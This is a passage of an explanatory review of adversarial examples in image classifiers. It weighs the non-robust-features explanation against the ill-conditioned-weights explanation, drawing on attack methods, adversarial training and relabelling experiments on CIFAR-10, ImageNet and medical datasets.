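# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: non-robust features or ill-conditioned weights

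## What are adversarial examples, and what are the two explanations?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and alters the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then assigns the picture to an unrelated class. Researchers have many ways to produce such inputs but don't agree on why they exist. One explanation is that images contain patterns that help predict the label but can be flipped by a small change, and that networks learn to use these patterns in ordinary training. Another is that the network's learned weight matrices stretch some directions of their input far more than others. Proponents of this second explanation recommend keeping the matrices close to orthonormal,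 a property defined below.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them their name. One of the networks they attacked was AlexNet, an image classifier published in 2012. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make it answer "ostrich". The search worked on randomly chosen pictures of different things. Over 64 images, the average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

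The direction of a change to an image matters more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also carried over from one network to another, which is called transfer. The team split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network on each half, and tested one network on adversarial examples made for the other. When they scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images, so the accidents of a single training run can't be the whole explanation.

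### Budgets and attacks

To compare models, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels.

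Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses these budgets, and *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 robust models from it for the ℓ∞ budget and 20 for the ℓ2 budget. The two budgets set different limits. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

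Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs modified by a stated attack within a stated budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. They also point out that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Nobody can try every permitted change, so a better attack may succeed where the known ones fail.

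The simplest attack in common use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for a network with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, for each pixel, which way to move it to make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget in that direction, in one step:

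x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is very large, but it is workable on MNIST because the pixels are nearly all black or white.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget, an operation written Π:

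x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, so it can follow a curved loss surface, which FGSM cannot. It can still fail, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss goes flat when a network is extremely confident, so the gradient rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. They showed this on a published defence by dividing all its output scores by a constant. The change altered none of the model's decisions, but PGD then found adversarial examples it had missed. This kind of apparent robustness is called gradient masking.

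Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. FAB also uses gradients, while Square Attack uses only the model's outputs. An input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10%. A defence tested only with FGSM or a short run of PGD may therefore score well because the test is weak. Some of the evidence for the weight-based explanation comes from such tests.

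### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs, generated afresh at each step against the network as it then stands. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error of an MNIST network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in its general form, as a minimum over a maximum:

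minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training input x, it finds the change δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low, averaged over the data (the E). In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. FGSM was too weak a substitute at large budgets. Networks trained against it overfitted to its examples and had no robustness to PGD.

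On CIFAR-10, at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Later models are much more robust. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues showed a few people the 2,629 images that the model got wrong. They estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked set at 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. Some of the attacked images are therefore hard for humans too, but the model still trails people by about 17 percentage points.

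Adversarial training works without any theory of why adversarial examples exist. It produces robust networks that can be compared with ordinary ones to test such theories.

### Stretching, Lipschitz constants and margins

The weight-based explanation uses some linear algebra. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 0.1, so a change of 0.01 becomes 0.03 in the first and 0.001 in the second.

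The factors 3 and 0.1 are the matrix's singular values. Non-diagonal matrices have singular values too. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Every matrix therefore rotates a vector, stretches it along perpendicular axes, and rotates it again (with reflections allowed).

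The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any vector, and here it is 3. The largest singular value divided by the smallest is the condition number, κ, which here is 30. A matrix with a large κ is ill-conditioned. A matrix can have a large κ even when its spectral norm is small. With 0.3 and 0.01 on the diagonal, for example, κ is still 30, but the matrix shrinks every change to its input. Orthonormal weights control both quantities. The rows or columns of an orthonormal matrix have length one and are mutually perpendicular, so its nonzero singular values all equal 1. If the matrix is square, κ = 1 and it preserves the length of every vector.

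The corresponding measure for a whole network is its Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, and that of ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant. This bound is often very loose, because the direction one layer stretches most may not line up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

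The remaining ingredient is the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. An attacker has to close this gap to change the decision, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can close. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built around this idea, give the resulting guarantee. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, no change shorter than

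margin / (√2 · L)

can flip the decision. The √2 is there because the attacker can push one score down and the other up at the same time.

Suppose the diagonal matrix above produces the scores for two classes directly. The input (1, 2) gets the scores 3 and 0.2, so the margin is 2.8. With L = 3, the guaranteed radius is 2.8 / (3√2), or about 0.66. The nearest point where the two scores are equal is 0.93 away, so the guarantee is valid but smaller than it could be. It also covers only whether the prediction changes, so a network that misclassifies an input gives the same wrong answer throughout the radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply both the margin and L by ten and leave the radius unchanged, so a smaller Lipschitz constant helps only if the margin does not shrink by the same factor.

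### Two earlier proposals

Szegedy and colleagues already had part of the weight-based idea. They computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product of these bounds allows a small change to grow by a factor of nearly 800,000. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist, because the worst case they describe may never occur. They suggested adding a penalty on the bounds to the training loss. The bounds did not explain why adversarial examples transfer.

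Goodfellow and colleagues looked instead at how small changes to many pixels add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, weights of size 0.1 and the usual ε of 8/255, the shift is 9.6. Moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 0.17, because most of the contributions cancel.

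On this view, a network is vulnerable because it behaves almost linearly near its inputs, so even a model without depth can be vulnerable. A linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. The proposal also holds that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same perturbation direction works against all of them. Salvatore and colleagues point out a weakness in this as a complete account. If networks were linear within the perturbation budget, PGD should do little better than FGSM, but it does much better.

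### The two explanations

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data and the training objective. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier comes to rely on any pattern that predicts the label. For a picture of a cat, these patterns include the ears and tail that a person would look for, but they may also include faint textures that no human would notice. Some of these patterns are non-robust features, which means that they correlate with the label in ordinary images, but a change within the budget can remove or reverse the correlation. On this account, an attacker creates an adversarial example by flipping such features, and the network misclassifies the image because it correctly detects a signal that normally predicts the label. This account also implies that adversarial examples transfer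 between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar features, and that networks will remain vulnerable until someone changes the data or the objective.

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, call ill-conditioning in the learned weight matrices "one of the contributing factors", a more modest claim than that of Ilyas and colleagues. If a layer's matrix is ill-conditioned, a change that is small relative to the layer's input can become much larger relative to its output, by a factor of up to the matrix's condition number, κ. An attacker who finds the directions that the matrices stretch can use them to make a small change grow as it passes through the network, until it changes the decision. Singh and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that penalises departures from orthonormality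 and so pulls κ towards 1. Ill-conditioning explains transfer less easily, because two networks trained separately have different matrices, and something would have to make them stretch the same input directions.

### What would show that either is a cause

Showing that a property makes networks vulnerable is much harder than finding one that vulnerable networks share. The most direct test is to change only the supposed cause and see whether robust accuracy changes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a different possible cause, the overlap between features that a network packs into too few dimensions. They controlled the overlap in small networks by narrowing one layer, and concluded that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Non-robust features or ill-conditioned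 weights could likewise produce adversarial examples in one network and be absent from another that is vulnerable for a different reason.

For both explanations, it is hard to change the proposed cause without changing anything else. A penalty that favours orthonormal weights lowers the condition number, but it also limits the spectral norm and may change the margins, so if robustness improves, we can't tell which of these was responsible. Similarly, filtering features out of a dataset changes the weights that a network learns from it.

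A genuine cause of adversarial examples should also be absent, or much weaker, in robust models. Salvatore and colleagues tested their own hypothesis this way. They attribute vulnerability to the high dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a given class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions; in the most robust networks, the figure is nearer 250. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once and the lower dimension may be another of its effects. A failed test is more decisive, because if robust networks have the supposed cause in full, it cannot be enough to make a network vulnerable.

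The two explanations are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may also arise in other ways, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. Both causes could also contribute to the same adversarial example. Training may give a weight matrix a large singular value in some direction because a faint but predictive pattern lies along that direction and the network must amplify it to use it. The data would then determine which directions are useful to an attacker, and the weights would determine how small a change is enough to alter the network's output.

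## Do images contain predictive features that small changes can flip?

The feature-based explanation requires that ordinary images contain non-robust features. Nobody can list all the patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested this indirectly. They edited training sets so that only certain kinds of pattern still predicted the label, trained new networks on the edited sets, and measured how well these networks classified ordinary test images.

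### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. "Furriness" would be a feature if someone wrote a function to compute it. They work with two classes, so that the label y is either +1 or −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

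The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so its average measures how well the two agree. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the agreement survives an attack:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, such as all changes up to a given ℓ2 norm, and the infimum (inf) is the feature's agreement with the label under the worst of those changes. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

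For example, suppose that a classifier must distinguish cats (+1) from dogs (−1), and that an attacker can shift any measurement of the image by up to 0.1. Ear shape measures 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A faint texture measures 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and rescaling it to variance 1 multiplies it by 20. Both features then have a usefulness of 1, the highest possible value. Under attack, the usefulness of the ear feature drops to 0.9. The attacker can move a cat's texture measurement from 0.05 to −0.05, which is −1 after rescaling, so the texture feature predicts the wrong class every time. Whether a feature is robust depends on how large a shift the attacker can make. If the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the texture feature's usefulness under attack would be 0.8, and it would count as robust.

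In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe restate the definitions in terms of accuracy for problems with more than two classes. They treat each feature as a classifier. Its usefulness is its accuracy on unmodified images, and its robustness is its accuracy when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature is useful and non-robust if it is more accurate on unmodified images than always guessing the most common class, but its robustness is about zero.

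### Why ordinary training treats them alike

In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, and takes the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

The simplest loss that training could minimise is the negative of the average agreement between this total and the label. When the two classes are equally common, the constant b drops out and the loss becomes

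−Σ w_f · E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ]

The loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, not its robustness. In the example above, a unit of weight on texture lowers the loss by the same amount as a unit of weight on ear shape. The losses people use in practice are more complicated, but they also depend only on the network's outputs for unmodified images.

Adversarial training changes this because it computes the loss after the attack. A classifier that uses only the texture feature, with weight w, has a loss of −w on ordinary images and +w on attacked ones, so adversarial training lowers the weight. For ear shape, the loss under attack is −0.9w, so training can keep increasing the weight.

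### The robustified dataset

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Researchers can't directly delete a feature from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, so the features it uses are the activations of the layer before it. Let g(x) be the list of these activations for an image x.

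They built the new training set from CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, adversarially at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick a second training image x₀ at random, without regard to its class.
3. Starting from x₀, adjust the pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps so that the activations come as close as possible to those of x, which means minimising ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image x_r.
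4. Add x_r to the new set with the label y.

The optimisation starts from a random image x₀ so that features the robust network doesn't use carry no information about the label y. Because x₀ is unrelated to y on average, those features stay uninformative if the optimisation changes only the features that the network does use. The method has to assume this condition holds, because nobody can check every other feature. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The control images mostly look like x₀, so to a person they appear to have the wrong labels.

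The team then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
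| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, ordinary training on the robustified images gave more than ten times the robust accuracy of ordinary training on the originals. The control set, made with the same kind of processing, gave almost no robustness, so the processing alone cannot explain the gain. Results were similar when the team built the robustified set from random noise instead of a random image, with 84.10% clean accuracy and 29.40% robust accuracy at the larger budget. Robust accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points when they attacked with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss function. This makes it less likely that a weak attack produced the result, although the team could not test with AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

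The experiment bears on explanations that blame the training method, because a network's robustness can change with the data while the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team concludes that no component of standard training, such as the ResNet architecture or stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable on every dataset. They do not regard the dataset as the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn the features in question.

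The robustified set still depends indirectly on adversarial training, because Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select its contents. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, for which the old network's weights would be meaningless. The images must therefore contain something that different architectures can learn, not just an encoding of those weights.

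It may also matter that the selection started from a robust network. Tsilivis and Kempe tried to get robustness by selecting features from models that had not been adversarially trained. They used kernel models, which approximate very wide neural networks and whose predictions split exactly into a sum of features. They ranked the features by their accuracy under FGSM and rebuilt each model from the most robust ones. This gave some robustness for telling cars from aeroplanes, but for the ten MNIST digits they could not get useful accuracy without losing that robustness. They concluded that the robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough for robust classification.

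Part of the large gap between 48.20% and the 82.48% of adversarial training comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. At the smaller budget, a network trained on the robustified images made from noise had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images, 62.49% on new images processed in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with a larger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and found 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It attributes this gap to non-robust features that survive in the robustified images. The construction therefore removes some of the vulnerability, but how much depends heavily on the budget.

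### Training on images with the wrong labels

Removing non-robust features, as in the robustified set, does not show whether those features are enough to classify images on their own. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features pointed to the right answer.

Ilyas and colleagues began with an ordinary ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as that class, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the change to at most 0.5. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. In their illustrated example, they change a picture of a dog slightly towards "cat" and add it to the new training set with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog. On the feature-based account, the image's robust features still indicate a dog, but its non-robust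 features now indicate a cat.

The team made two versions of the training set. In the random-target set, they drew each target at random from all the classes. In the fixed-target set, they gave every image of one class the label of the next class in the list. They trained new networks on each set and tested them on normal images with their correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine kinds of animal. They used an ℓ2 budget of 3 for Restricted ImageNet because its images are larger.

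| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would get 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on images with apparently wrong labels scored between four and six times as high. Their accuracy also held up on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected. The network trained on random targets got 55% on it, and the one trained on fixed targets got 44%.

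Restricted ImageNet needs a different baseline because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. If every class has equally many test images, always answering "dog" scores about 58%. But neither relabelled set favours that answer, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and the fixed rule gives the dogs some other label.

These results count against the view that adversarial changes exploit only accidents of one trained network. Engstrom and colleagues reason that if a network put a large weight on some quantity unrelated to the classes of real images, an attacker could fool it by shifting that quantity. A new network trained on the altered images would learn to rely on the quantity too, but its accuracy on ordinary test photographs would be no better than guessing, because the quantity doesn't help classify them.

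### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, a network might do well on the test because it has learned a robust feature, even though only non-robust features were meant to predict the labels. Suppose again that the ear feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random labels have no correlation with ear shape, but the attack moves each image's ear measurement by 0.1 towards its new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn this weak signal and then classify ordinary photographs by their ears. Engstrom and colleagues use an example of this kind and say that the possibility of such leakage of robust features was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set.

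With fixed targets and only two classes, every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". Ear shape then has a correlation of −1 with the new labels, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned to use ears from this set would classify ordinary cats as dogs, lowering its test accuracy. The attack reverses the texture feature, however, so texture agrees with the new labels, and the rule that the network learns from it also works on ordinary photographs.

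A network trained on fixed targets can therefore reduce its training loss by using robust features, which predict the shifted label, or non-robust features, which predict the correct label of an ordinary image. Ilyas and colleagues found that 43.7% of the network's test answers matched the correct label and 16.2% matched the shifted one, so it relied more on non-robust features. About 40% matched neither, so much of what the network learned did not carry over to ordinary images.

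They also rebuilt both sets by attacking an adversarially trained network. The attack could seldom change that network's prediction within the budget, so it should have flipped few useful features. A new network trained on the fixed-target version gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had learned the wrong labels from the robust features, as the account predicts. A network trained on the random-target version gave the correct label for 25.2%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Leakage of robust features would explain this and is a reason to trust the 43.7% more than the 63.3%.

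The fixed-target result also makes up for a weakness in the formal definitions. A feature can count as useful and non-robust even if its predictive part is not its fragile part. For example, the sum of a robust signal, such as ear shape, and a fragile pattern that predicts nothing could satisfy the definition. If networks relied on such mixtures, the attack would flip only the part that predicts nothing. Ear shape in the fixed-target set would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to give ordinary images the shifted label. It mostly gave them the correct label instead, so the features that the attack flipped must have been predictive.

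*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both relabelling experiments and again found accuracy well above chance on ordinary test images. Useful non-robust features therefore exist in these datasets, and standard attacks flip them. These experiments do not measure what share of adversarial examples work by flipping these features.

### Transfer between architectures

The feature-based explanation of transfer is that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. Researchers can test this by checking whether adversarial examples made for one network transfer more often to architectures that are better at learning the non-robust features that network uses.

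Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50 and used its accuracy on ordinary test images to measure how well that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture on the normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were fooled more often in the second. This relationship held even when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's target class.

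Five points and a single source network are weak evidence for a general relationship. An architecture may score higher on both measurements because it resembles a ResNet-50 in some unidentified way. Still, the result is what the feature-based account predicts. Tsilivis and Kempe's results with kernel models also fit this account. When they plotted how useful each model's features were against how robust they were, the plots for different architectures looked much the same within a dataset.

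### Medical images

The useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet might exist only because of how people took or selected these photographs of everyday things. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for such features in five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images including tissue slides, chest X-rays, ultrasound images and CT scans. They trained a convolutional network on each dataset, perturbed each correctly classified image towards a random target class within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and relabelled it as that class. They then trained a new network of the same architecture on the relabelled images.

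All five new networks scored well above chance on the normal test images. On PathMNIST, which consists of tissue slides, accuracy was 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it was 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. These are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for the separate classes, so a network cannot raise its score by favouring a common diagnosis. Because the team used only random targets, some of the accuracy may come from leaked robust features. But if the team excluded the true class from the draw, the target in the PneumoniaMNIST experiment was always the other class, which made it in effect a fixed-target test.

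Mouton and colleagues also tested how much networks depend on non-robust features. They trained more networks adversarially, penalising any difference between the outputs for an image and for its attacked version. They compared these networks with the ordinary ones on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, changed contrast and JPEG compression. The balanced accuracies for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, were as follows.

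| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the ordinary networks had near-zero accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones kept 57% to 74%. When the team doubled the perturbation limit to 8/255, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy slightly more.

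If non-robust features help with ordinary images, a network that cannot use them should lose accuracy, and these networks did. This comparison is indirect, because adversarial training is also harder than ordinary training in other ways, which may explain some of the loss. The gain on corrupted images suggests that the features an attacker can flip are often also fragile under changes not designed to fool the network. The team did not try adding blurred or noisy images to the training set in ordinary training, which might have narrowed the difference. They also tested only 32-by-32-pixel images and a single convolutional architecture.

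### Why training might prefer non-robust features

The definitions explain why ordinary training doesn't discourage non-robust features, but not why it would favour them over robust features that predict the label equally well. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) proves that training does favour them in a simplified setting, where a two-layer network is trained by gradient descent on artificial data.

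Each artificial image consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y. These are vectors of length one, and all of them are mutually perpendicular. A patch contains one of the two features, multiplied by a positive strength, plus random noise ξ:

robust patch: x_p = α_p · u_y + ξ_p

non-robust patch: x_p = β_p · v_y + ξ_p

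The results depend on two assumptions about the strengths. First, robust features are much stronger than non-robust ones, so α is far larger than β, which is only about as large as the noise. Second, non-robust features appear in so many more patches that the sum of β^τ over the non-robust patches far exceeds the sum of α^τ over the robust ones, where τ is a constant of at least 3. Li and Li compare this with photographs, in which a cat's ears fill a few patches and the rest looks like faint texture or noise. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε is about the size of β, which is enough to replace a non-robust feature but too small to change a robust one much.

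In this setting, a network can reduce the training loss almost to zero using only the robust features or only the non-robust features, but it resists attack only if it uses the robust ones. Because both solutions achieve a low loss, which one the network reaches depends on which features it learns faster.

Li and Li follow two quantities through training: A, the amount of the robust feature in the network's weights, and B, the amount of the non-robust feature. Both start out small. The network uses a smoothed version of ReLU that grows like a cube near zero, and as a result each early training step adds

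to A, an amount proportional to A² · Σ α_p³

to B, an amount proportional to B² · Σ β_p³

where the sums run over the robust and the non-robust patches respectively. In one of their simulations, each image has a single robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster even though the robust feature is twice as strong. The squares make the lead widen as training goes on. Once B is large enough for the network to classify the training images confidently, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, and A stops growing while it is still small.

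Their theorem on standard training makes this precise for large d. With high probability, the trained network classifies every training image correctly and has a clean test error close to zero, but its error under attack is close to 100%. The attack removes v_y from each non-robust patch and adds the non-robust feature of another class at strength ε. This change doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it fools every network trained this way. In this model, then, adversarial examples transfer for the reason the feature-based account gives.

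A second theorem covers adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack at each update. At first, the network's outputs hardly respond to its input, so the attack is weak and B grows as before. Once B reaches a certain size, the attack becomes strong enough to cancel the non-robust patches, but not the robust ones, and B stops growing. In the simulation, the budget is 1.2, so a robust patch of strength 2 keeps at least 40% of its strength, while a non-robust patch of strength 1 can lose all of it. A therefore keeps growing until it dominates, and the final network has close to zero error under any attack within the budget. Both phases were clear in the simulation. The network had perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy for about the first 150 of 1,000 passes through the data, and then its robust accuracy began to rise.

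To see whether real networks behave similarly, Li and Li used the activation-matching method described above to make robust and non-robust versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers). They measured a network's accuracy on each version during training. On all three datasets, ordinary training made networks accurate mainly on the non-robust versions, and adversarial training increased accuracy on the robust versions relative to the non-robust ones.

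The theorems establish what follows if data have this structure, and the result depends largely on the central assumption that non-robust features are weak but very common. The experiments on real images agree with the conclusion but don't measure the strengths α and β that the proof depends on. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks, and Li and Li name deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as the next cases to study. The model's adversarially trained network classifies clean images almost perfectly, whereas in practice adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and 12 on PathMNIST. The robust features in real images may not be sufficient for perfect classification, as they are in the model.

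## How many adversarial examples do non-robust features explain?

Ilyas and colleagues showed in their relabelling experiments that standard attacks flip features that help predict the label, but they didn't show how many adversarial examples work this way. In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on their paper and the team's replies. Two of the commenters tested how widely the paper's conclusions apply.

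### Robust features in the relabelled images

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the accuracy in the relabelling experiments could come from leaked robust features. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. The features are linear, so Goh could calculate exactly how far an attacker can move them and prove that they were robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten features.

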